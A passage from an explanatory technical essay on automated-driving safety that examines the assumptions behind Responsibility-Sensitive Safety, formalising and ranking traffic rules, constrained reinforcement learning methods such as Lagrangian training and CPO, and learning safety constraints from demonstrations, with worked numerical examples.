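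Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set two similar aims for RSS, that it be "sound" and "useful". They give the example of a rule that allows a lane change only into a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, which would not be useful because it would block traffic in most societies. They call a rule sound if it agrees with how people interpret the duty of care. This is weaker than the first test, because a driver can take reasonable care and still hit somebody.

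### From RSS to a safety goal

To argue that a car meets its safety goals because it follows RSS, engineers need three further premises:

1. The situations behind the rules include every dangerous situation in the ODD.
2. Simple equations of motion describe road users well enough.
3. Engineers and regulators can agree on realistic values for the parameters.

If one of these premises is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the road the car is on.

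### Situations the rules leave out

RSS covers more than a list of test scenarios could, because one formula applies to every combination of speeds and gaps. Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *MakSafe* that even a large scenario library cannot guarantee coverage of all the ways traffic may develop from a given moment. But the designers of RSS still had to decide which kinds of interaction to model, such as following, cutting in and crossing, and what to assume in each.

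Koopman and colleagues list events that break those assumptions. The car ahead may slide backwards down an icy hill, or stop abruptly against a boulder that has just fallen onto the road. The rear car's brakes may fade from heat. A cargo spill may suddenly make the road slippery, and they cite a real spill of slime eels.

A more ordinary case on their list is the cut-out, in which the car ahead swerves and reveals a much slower vehicle. Suppose the automated car is following at 20 m/s with the required gap of 40.4 metres, and a broken-down van comes into view 55 metres away. Under the same parameters, which assume braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 65.4 metres to stop, so it would have to brake at about 4.9 m/s² to avoid the van. To be safe without braking harder than assumed, it would have to stay about 60 metres behind every vehicle that might be hiding another, which is about 50% more than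 the required gap. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into that space.

The rules also depend on concepts that are less clear than they seem. Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use the question "what is a lane?" to show how hard it is to define a system's behaviour in terms that a human would understand. RSS defines a lane precisely as a smooth centre line made of straight pieces and arcs, with a known width at every point. After a snowfall, though, drivers may follow the ruts left by earlier traffic, and the mapped lane then no longer determines who is cutting in on whom.

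### Braking on real roads

The 40.4-metre gap relied on the rear car braking at 4 m/s² or more. If the car can manage only 3 m/s², its braking distance from 21 m/s rises from 55.1 to 73.5 metres, and the formula gives

$$10.25+73.5-25=58.75\ \text{metres},$$

or about 58.8 metres. A car that had kept the earlier distance would hit the front car, which by then is stationary, at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). It would have complied with its minimum distance until the front car braked, and then been unable to carry out the proper response.

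No component has to fail for this to happen. A car's braking force cannot exceed the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing its tyres onto the road, and on a descent gravity works against the brakes as well. On a slope of angle θ the best available deceleration is

$$a=g\,(\mu\cos\theta-\sin\theta).$$

With μ = 0.41, the maximum braking deceleration is 4.0 m/s² on a flat road and 3.0 m/s² on a 10 per cent descent. Bends reduce it further, because cornering uses some of the same grip. The car in front may have more grip on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes hard on a cleared tyre track in snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

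They also found collisions that the RSS formula misses. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. An engineer who wants to pass the second test might relax this for a heavy lorry and assume that it brakes at no more than 3 m/s². Suppose the lorry is doing 20 m/s and the car behind is doing 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². With the other parameters unchanged, the original formula gives a minimum gap of 8.6 metres, but the car closes 21.3 metres on the lorry before their speeds match. The formula misses the collision because it compares only the positions where the vehicles would stop. Koopman and colleagues add a check for the moment of equal speed, which gives the correct minimum of 21.3 metres.

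Predicting what other drivers will do is harder than calculating braking distances. RSS assumes the worst braking within set limits. Forecasting likely movement instead allows closer driving but fails whenever the forecast is wrong. The MakSafe framework, by Labzhaniia and colleagues, uses a forecast that assumes each surrounding vehicle keeps its present acceleration. It expresses safety rules as executable code and checks a rule in well under a millisecond.

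In an example from Labzhaniia and colleagues, a car travelling at 5 m/s reaches a fork, where it must follow one of two vehicles about 5.5 metres ahead. The right vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s and the left at 5 m/s. The rule requires a time to collision of more than two seconds, so MakSafe rejects the right branch, where the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. It accepts the left branch because the gap there is not shrinking. If the left vehicle then braked at 4 m/s² and the car held its speed, they would collide after 1.7 seconds. The researchers state that their verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast.

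*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, points out that some assumption about other vehicles is unavoidable. Designers have to trade off how seldom an assumption fails against how much room it leaves the vehicle to drive.

### Agreeing on the numbers

The hardest RSS parameter to set is the front car's maximum braking, because the car behind cannot inspect the front car's brakes. With no upper limit, the formula treats every vehicle as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say normal traffic could not flow under this assumption, and they want regulators to choose a reasonable limit.

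Measuring how people drive is not enough to choose the constraint parameters. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies on recorded driving in which parameters that matched average human behaviour could be too lax in bad conditions and still inefficient in normal ones. An average is also a poor basis for a guarantee because about half of drivers may brake harder than a typical value.

Some newer work lets the parameters vary. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting traffic, infers limits on acceleration and braking from each vehicle's recent movements, to avoid excessive caution. This is sensible for forecasting, but basing a safety guarantee on such limits is risky because a few seconds of ordinary driving seldom include an emergency stop. If the system inferred a braking limit of 6 m/s² because the car ahead had been driven gently, the required gap in the standard example would fall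 from 40.4 to 32 metres, even though the driver could still brake at 8 m/s².

The same formula can also be too cautious for other purposes. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical situations for testing, replaces the RSS distances with a variant closer to the physical limits because the original ones are intentionally conservative. It describes this caution as desirable for guarantees at deployment but a hindrance when searching for situations that are dangerous yet still solvable.

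Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small regions called micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove a separate safe distance for the worst case in each region and can test that worst case on a track. The car switches between regions as conditions change. It can also switch before a hazard is confirmed, for example when approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow.

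This is the most convincing way to pass both tests at once, because the car keeps long distances only where it needs them. But it adds the assumption that the car has selected the right region. If the car mistakes the icy hill for dry road, the proof for dry road doesn't apply. The car would have to detect the difference while driving, and it may need to test itself from time to time to detect some conditions, such as the state of its brakes.

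### The semantic gap

Even a perfectly calibrated following distance covers only what its designers thought to specify. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) define the *semantic gap* as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They trace it to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For an automated car, someone has to write down what a human driver would fill in when a rule is incomplete.

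A fixed constraint can fail to ensure safety because the goals are badly chosen, a rule is badly worded, its numbers are wrong, or the car misjudges the quantities that the rule mentions. A mistake in the choice of goals is the hardest to find by checking formulas, because every formula may be correct.

A robotaxi standing still in front of a fire engine keeps its distance from everything, so it satisfies a collision rule while obstructing the emergency crew. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that Texas would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of automated fleets after robotaxis blocked first responders. Stopping is also the usual fallback when a shield or monitor finds a problem, so adding more collision rules could make such obstructions more frequent. Engineers could add a rule to give way to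 emergency vehicles, but it would have to cover a hose across the road, a police officer's hand signals and a crew that wants the car to drive over the kerb.

Training a policy does not close the gap between intended and specified behaviour. Burton, Habli and colleagues argue that machine learning removes the need to specify all behaviour in advance, but that showing the learned behaviour meets the intention is equally difficult. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) reduces the gap but makes the car less capable.

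### Traffic law as formulas

Traffic law already contains many of the rules of driving, so researchers have tried to turn it into formulas that a car can check. German law, for example, generally requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) turns this rule into a condition on speeds and braking rates. The condition needs a maximum braking rate for each vehicle, which the rule does not specify, so there is the same disagreement over which values to use as with RSS.

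Researchers can express most rules formally once they settle on an interpretation. *LawBreaker* (2022) reports that 37 of 40 relevant Chinese rules for vehicles could be written in its specification language, although existing simulators could test only 21. One rule requires drivers to ensure safety when they pass a flashing yellow light. The formal version has to replace "ensure safety" with a measurable condition, and a car that meets that condition may still fail to do what the legislators meant.

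Courts add further detail to traffic rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) collects 20 rules that German courts derived from one road marking, the solid white line. A driver may not cross the line to overtake, and a driver who is still overtaking where the line begins must abandon the manoeuvre if finishing it would require the other lane. But a driver may cross the line where it marks the edge of the carriageway, and properly stowed cargo may project over it if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger.

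Zin and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to translate each rule into the logic programming language Prolog. It translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly when prompted to describe the traffic scene first, and 12 when it translated directly from examples. No method captured the rule that a driver must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Newer models would probably make fewer logical mistakes. But the model also produced conditions such as "safe distance" without a number, which newer models could not fix because the law contains no number. The translations also did not consistently establish which rule takes priority when two conflict.

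Some laws cannot be written as constraints on the car's present state alone. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, notes that research on safe reinforcement learning has concentrated on simple restrictions such as a speed limit. Careless driving involves conduct over time, so checking for it requires a history of what the car did. Causing death by careless driving also requires that the driving caused the death, and other offences depend on intent. Designers can turn a rule about a sequence of events into a rule about the present state by adding a memory variable, but many such rules make the state large and the policy harder to train.

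### Ranking rules that conflict

A car that meets a fallen tree on a road with a solid line may have to choose between breaking a traffic rule and blocking the road. Ashton compares this to deadlock in computing and suggests that the laws may need an order of priority. *Defeasible* logic can handle exceptions by letting a more specific rule override a general one. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) applies it to Queensland's overtaking rules.

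Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a more general system, which the company nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. Each rule *r* assigns every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*) that measures how badly the outcome violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A *rulebook* ranks the rules, and outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

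$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

A preferred outcome may be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. If "avoid collisions" ranks above "stay within the line", the car crosses the line to avoid the tree, provided the other lane is empty.

Because the rulebook ranks its rules, it can always be used to choose an action, even when every option is bad. But it no longer meets the first test, because a ranked rule excludes an outcome only if something better is available, whereas a fixed constraint always excludes it. The rulebook therefore guarantees only that the car breaks the rules as little as possible.

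In one of nuTonomy's experiments, the ranking of collisions determined which collision the planner chose. The planner was doing 9.5 m/s when it received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both approaching slowly. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it could not avoid both. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before impact. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the planner's own fault, the planner stayed in its lane and accepted a faster impact with the vehicle driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues say that this second ranking captures the idea of RSS. The experiment also shows that a rule written to avoid blame can increase harm.

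RSS avoids conflicts between duties by leaving some of them out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that they could not require a front car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the front car might have to brake for a third car at the same moment. The omission keeps the proof simple, but it also means that a driver who departs from the proper response to help someone else can be held responsible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises RSS for assigning responsibility wrongly in such cases.

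In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited ODD. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Because ranking all 19,900 pairs of rules separately would be impractical, they proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups. They argued that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by regulation after an informed public debate, not by engineers. Work on ranked rules continues, for example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), but improving the planner does not settle whether avoiding legal fault should take priority over reducing the severity of a crash.

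### What a conditional proof is worth

Defenders of RSS can accept much of this. They never promised safety without assumptions, and they argue that regulators can set the disputed values, with different values for wet roads, ice, and human or automated drivers. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 supports this approach. For common driving situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, but does not specify their values.

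Regulation would make the parameters legitimate and comparable between manufacturers. It would also let courts determine who was at fault when a driver exceeded the assumed limits. But drivers could still brake harder than the legal figure, so regulation would not guarantee that the assumptions hold on the road.

A conditional proof is arguably more useful than no proof. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats the RSS rules as a contract, so the guarantee comes with the conditions under which it holds. A thousand simulated drives without a crash don't specify when that result will hold. The conditions also give investigators a short list of possible causes if a car with such a proof hits the vehicle ahead.

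For the following distance, the list consists of the proof's five assumptions, two about the front car, two about the rear car and one about the measurements. If the software implements the rule correctly, a collision with the vehicle ahead requires at least one of them to fail, so for any hour of driving

$$P(\text{collision})\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails}).$$

The remaining guarantee is exact, but only as strong as the evidence for its assumptions. If this bound alone had to limit collisions to one in a billion hours, each assumption could fail on average only once in five billion hours. Koopman and colleagues doubt that engineers could reduce even random sensor errors to such rates, because a car has too little time to average many measurements before it must act.

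The true collision rate may be far lower than the bound, since most failures do no harm. For example, brakes that can deliver only 3 m/s² matter when the car has to stop hard and is close to its minimum distance. The fixed constraint permits both a policy that usually leaves 60 metres, which would avoid a collision during the emergency stop in the standard example, and one that usually leaves 40.4 metres, which would not.

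## How does constrained learning build limits into training?

A minimum following distance of 40.4 metres stops a policy from driving closer than that, but gives it no incentive to keep a larger gap, such as 60 metres. Constrained learning changes the policy itself. Developers assign a number, the *cost*, to each unsafe event during training, and set a *cost limit*, the maximum cost the policy may incur. Training then searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit.

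### Separate totals for reward and danger

The mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, adopt from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost function *C* and a limit *d* to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process. If *J*(π) is the expected return of a policy π and *J_C*(π) its expected total cost, the problem is

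$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

If the cost function assigns 1 to each near-collision and later costs count in full, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one near-collision per hundred trips. Developers can add further limits, for example on leaving the lane, each with its own cost function.

The simpler alternative is a fixed penalty, as in the lorry example, where a collision lost 100 points. Training then maximises *J*(π) − *wJ_C*(π) for some weight *w*. Developers choose the weight but care about the resulting cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the two have no straightforward relation. Finding a good weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

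Achiam and colleagues showed how sensitive the results can be to the weight. Their simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a weight of 1, it earned a high reward but violated the limit heavily. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method lets the training program find the weight. It combines reward and cost in one expression:

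$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The *multiplier* λ sets how heavily cost is penalised. To see how the expression encodes the limit, suppose that λ always takes the value that makes the expression smallest. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers the expression without bound. If a policy is within the limit, the smallest value is *J*(π), reached at λ = 0. The policy that maximises this smallest value therefore solves the original problem.

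Training programs work in the opposite order. For a fixed λ, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward *R* − λ*C*. Let *g*(λ) be the highest value of the expression over all policies. *g*(λ) is never lower than the best return within the limit, because any policy π that meets the limit scores at least its own return, *J*(π). The lowest value of *g* is the *dual value*, and the *duality gap* is the dual value minus the best return within the limit.

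The training loop looks for this lowest value:

1. Update the policy to earn more of the combined reward *R* − λ*C*.
2. Run a batch of simulated trips with the new policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, using a step size η:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

4. Return to step 1.

In principle, step 1 should train the policy until it stops improving. This can take too much computation, so many programs make only a small policy update in each round and change λ more slowly than the policy.

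### A worked example

Suppose the limit is 0.01 near-collisions per trip, and training can produce two policies for a motorway. The cautious one stays behind lorries, earns a reward of 6 per trip and has no near-collisions. The assertive one overtakes whenever it can, earns a reward of 10 and has 0.04 near-collisions per trip.

If the car drives assertively on a fraction *q* of its trips, its average reward is 6 + 4*q* and its average cost is 0.04*q*. The cost limit allows *q* to be at most one quarter, so the best mixture has an average reward of 7.

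The dual value is the same. For a given λ, the cautious policy scores 6 + 0.01λ, because its cost is 0.01 below the limit, and the assertive policy scores 10 − 0.03λ. A mixture scores somewhere in between, so

$$g(\lambda)=\max\{\,6+0.01\lambda,\;10-0.03\lambda\,\}.$$

The first expression rises with λ and the second falls. They meet at λ = 100, where both equal 7, so the duality gap is zero. The multiplier also shows how much the limit reduces performance. Raising the limit by 0.001 would permit 2.5 percentage points more assertive trips and raise the average reward by 0.1, or 100 per unit of cost.

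However, the limit holds only on average. On the quarter of its trips when the car drives assertively, its cost is 0.04, four times the limit, and its caution on the other trips does not protect those passengers.

Instead of mixing its behaviour trip by trip, a car can randomise its actions in a few situations. For problems with finitely many states and actions and limits on long-run average cost, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an optimal policy with *K* limits never has to randomise in more than *K* states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar bound for discounted rewards. With one limit, the car could behave predictably everywhere except at one size of gap, where it would sometimes pull out and sometimes wait. An investigator would then find that the car had treated two identical situations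 differently by chance.

### Why the gap is zero, and what that leaves open

Without mixing, the best policy within the limit would earn only 6, so the dual value of 7 would be too high. Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The cautious policy meets Slater's condition here because its cost of 0 is below the limit of 0.01.

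The result is not obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy, and such problems often have a gap. The proof describes each policy by its *occupation measure*, the share of discounted time that the car spends in each combination of state and action. Expected return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a policy that produces it. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which is enough to close the gap. In the example, the best reward rises in a straight line from 6 to 10 as the limit rises from 0 to 0.04. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already used linear programming to show that the gap vanishes under suitable conditions.

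A neural network cannot represent every possible policy. If it can match the action probabilities of any policy to within an error ε in every state, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100 in this bound. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks used in practice do not meet this condition, because they output only a mean action and sometimes a variance. Such a network has trouble representing "either pull out fully or stay in lane", since its most probable steering angle may lie between the two.

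The theorem also assumes that the environment always follows the same transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these probabilities may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. In this example, the gap is zero only when the range shrinks to a single value. Developers face this harder problem if they want a limit to hold both in the simulator and on a road that differs from it.

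Even with a zero gap, the training loop may never produce the best policy. This happens in the worked example if the step size is 1,000 and the multiplier λ starts at 5. While λ is below 100, step 1 produces the assertive policy, whose cost is 0.03 above the limit, so λ rises by 30 each round, to 35, 65, 95 and 125. Above 100, step 1 produces the cautious policy, and λ falls by 10 each round, to 115, 105 and 95. The loop then repeats one assertive round and three cautious ones. The average reward over these four rounds is 7 and the average cost is 0.01, but no round produces the mixture. If developers froze the policy from a random round of this cycle, they would have a one in four chance of releasing the assertive one.

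*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this switching with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another region. At the correct multipliers, every policy scores the same, so the multipliers don't determine which one to choose, and no fixed penalty solves this problem either.

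Their remedy is to make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating it after training. They tested it on a task in which a robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met every requirement. But in a car, the multiplier would depend on how much danger the car had recently faced. The car would drive more assertively after a week with little danger, even though the network's parameters were frozen. Engineers would have to test the policy at every value the multiplier could reach on the road.

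### Constrained policy optimisation

In Lagrangian training, intermediate policies can exceed the limit by a wide margin. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training, which matters most when a robot learns in the real world. Starting from the current policy π_k, each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

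The *advantage* *A* is how much more return an action brings than the current policy's usual behaviour in that state, and *A_C* is the same quantity for cost. The first condition keeps the predicted cost of the new policy within the limit. This prediction uses the states the current policy visits, so it becomes unreliable if the new policy behaves very differently. The second condition therefore requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved, to be at most a small number δ.

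Unlike the Lagrangian loop, CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no permitted update would bring it back under, CPO leaves reward out of the update and only reduces cost.

If each update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^{2}},$$

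where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This is a proof of *near*-satisfaction, and the margin can be large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 1,400 times ε_C. An ε_C of only 0.001 would then allow a cost of 1.4 above the limit, which is useless if the limit is 0.01.

CPO did much better in tests than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in circles or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit in the simpler tasks and kept it roughly within the limit in the others. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update usually met the limit in the end but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. For example, the four-legged robot stayed within the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could.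 Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented such violations in the tasks where the researchers tried it, but could greatly reduce the reward.

They also added a safety margin by penalising the policy for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as well as for being in one. This margin almost fully compensated for the remaining approximation errors.

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) later chose a Lagrangian method over CPO, citing benchmark studies that found the Lagrangian method conservative but at least as good.

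### Limits per state and limits on the worst trips

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still be dangerous in some conditions. If nine trips in ten are on empty roads with a cost of zero, the tenth can be in heavy rain with a cost of 0.1, and the average still meets a limit of 0.01.

One response is to set a limit for each step or state. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cumulative limits, which apply to a total or an average, from instantaneous limits, which apply at every step. An instantaneous limit might cap the probability of a crash during the next step, in any weather. Most methods for constrained Markov decision processes use cumulative limits. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to convert a cumulative limit into a condition on each state, using Lyapunov functions, a tool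 from control theory. If the car meets the condition in every state, the total cost of the trip stays within its limit.

Another response is to limit the average cost of the worst trips. Suppose one policy has a near-collision with a cost of 1 on one trip in 100, and another has a crash with a cost of 100 on one trip in 10,000. Both have an average cost of 0.01 per trip. But in the worst 0.1 per cent of trips, the average cost is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. A limit of 2 would exclude only the second policy.

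This tail average is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, apply it to the return *Z* at junctions without signals, where low returns are the bad outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Z\;\middle|\;Z\le \mathrm{VaR}_{\beta}(Z)\,\right]$$

VaR_β is the return that separates the worst fraction β of outcomes from the rest, and CVaR_β is the average return within that worst fraction. Their policy picks the action with the highest CVaR instead of the highest overall average. This maximises CVaR without setting a limit on it, but Brunke and colleagues review Lagrangian methods that do set limits on CVaR.

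Tail averages are difficult to estimate because they depend on events that seldom occur in training. About 90 per cent of 1,000-trip batches with the second policy would contain no crash, making the policy look perfectly safe. Li and colleagues use a tail average but also correct the learned policy's actions with a control barrier function, stating that the policy still lacks formal guarantees.

### Three levels of safety

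Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into three levels. In the following table, *c_t* is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too short at step *t*, and 0 otherwise.

| Level | Condition | Meaning for the following distance |
|---|---|---|
| I: encouraged | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d$, or a penalty in the reward | The number of steps with too short a gap is small on average |
| II: met with a stated probability | $\Pr(c_t\le 0)\ge p$ at every step | At any given step, the gap is probably long enough |
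| III: guaranteed | $c_t\le 0$ at every step | The gap is never too short |

Level II can allow frequent violations even when *p* is close to 1. If a car makes ten decisions a second and *p* is 0.999, the condition allows an average of 36 violations an hour.

Brunke and colleagues place CPO and other methods that limit expected cost at Level I. A shield with a proof reaches Level III as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can you trust your Agent?* that most work on reinforcement learning aims at Level I, because stronger guarantees usually need a model of the system and have worked only on problems with relatively few dimensions. They also note that researchers nearly always measure safety in the training environment. Even if a limit holds exactly in the simulator, this is therefore no evidence that it will hold around drivers who behave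 differently from the simulated ones.

Setting a Level I limit to zero requires the average cost to be zero, so violations must have zero probability, as in Level III. But no policy can then stay strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails, and Gu and colleagues warn that such strict limits can lead to very poor rewards. Training also relies on samples, and a batch without violations does not show that their probability is zero.

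Realistic limits on crashes cause nearly the same difficulty. Suppose the limit is one collision in a million trips and the policy collides a hundred times as often. About 90 per cent of batches of 1,000 trips would contain no collision, and the loop would lower the multiplier after each one. After the rare batch with a collision, it would raise the multiplier sharply. These updates are right on average but far too noisy to be much use. Developers therefore penalise warning signs that occur more often, such as short gaps or hard braking, and have to decide which signs to include.

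### Who specifies the cost?

Constrained learning removes the need to guess a penalty weight, but somebody must still define the unsafe events and set the limit. Baert and colleagues call this a key limitation, because the methods require a well-defined set of constraints, and specifying one correctly and completely is complex. Gu and colleagues describe a trade-off much like the one for fixed constraints, since a loose cost function may not keep the car safe and a very conservative one can ruin its performance.

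If developers assign a cost of 1 whenever the gap is shorter than the RSS distance, they need the same braking figures as a shield does, and those figures are open to the same disputes. They can avoid these figures by assigning a cost only to collisions, which a simulator can detect without a formula for safe distance. But they then have to decide how hard the simulated drivers brake, which moves the disputed assumption into the simulator. A cost for collisions also does not make a robotaxi get out of the way of a fire engine.

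The cost function has an advantage over a rule that the car must check on the road because it can use information available only in the simulator, such as another vehicle's exact grip or what its driver is about to do. It can also penalise a manoeuvre after the outcome is known. An imprecise cost function can therefore still improve the policy, whereas an imprecise shield may block safe actions or allow dangerous ones.

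### Learning the limits from safe drivers

One way to address the specification problem is to infer the limits from people who already drive safely. Drivers have different destinations and tastes but share constraints such as keeping a safe distance. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, used this idea to build the CoCoRL method, which works without information about what each driver was trying to achieve.

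CoCoRL summarises each driver by the average totals of some measured features. Suppose one safe driver spends 4 seconds per trip above the speed limit and none too close to the car ahead, while another spends no time speeding and 2 seconds too close. If every true cost is a weighted sum of these features, a policy halfway between them, with 2 seconds of speeding and 1 second too close, must also be safe, because an average cannot exceed a limit that neither driver exceeds. In general, if **f**(π) lists the feature totals of a policy and **φ** contains the unknown weights of one cost, then

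$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\quad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \boldsymbol\varphi^{\top}\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\boldsymbol\varphi^{\top}\mathbf f(\pi_i)\le d.$$

The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. CoCoRL converts the hull's boundaries into cost limits and trains a new policy within them, using an ordinary constrained-learning method. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe without further assumptions, since any policy outside the hull might violate some constraint that fits the demonstrations. In the example, even a driver who never speeds or follows too closely is outside the hull, because the demonstrations don't establish that less speeding is safer.

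Inverse reinforcement learning, a more familiar approach, infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains a policy on it. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can produce unsafe policies, however well the reward is inferred. The best policy within a limit may have to choose randomly between actions, as in the worked example. With an ordinary reward, at least one of the best policies always involves no random choice, and training may return that policy, which may break the limit.

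Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator, at a four-way junction where the car could turn left, turn right or go straight on. The features included speed, position, crashes and leaving the road. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different rewards but the same constraints. The team ran one test under unchanged conditions and two tests of transfer. In the first transfer test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In the second, the team used CoCoRL to infer constraints among very defensive drivers, then tested those constraints among very aggressive ones.

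CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings and earned high returns with about 200 demonstrations. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Directly reusing the best demonstrated policy worked very well under unchanged conditions, but did much worse on the new task and was unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

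When the optimiser could not find a policy within the inferred limits, the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction and earned no reward, so part of the safety record comes from these stops. Each setting also had only five random seeds. But every policy the optimiser found within the limits was safe.

The test with aggressive drivers transferred only the constraints, so CoCoRL could look for a new policy suited to that traffic. A released car with a frozen policy could not do this. The proof still covers any new policy inside the hull as long as the features and true limits stay the same, but the hull may contain no useful policy for different traffic.

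The method also relies on human judgement to specify the constraints. The proof requires every demonstration to be safe, which Lindner and colleagues could ensure because they generated the demonstrations under known constraints. Human drivers sometimes tailgate, and CoCoRL would treat tailgating as safe if it appeared in the data. Somebody must also choose features that capture every relevant danger. The inferred limits apply to averages, so they provide Level I safety. Estimating those averages twice as precisely takes about four times as many recorded trips.

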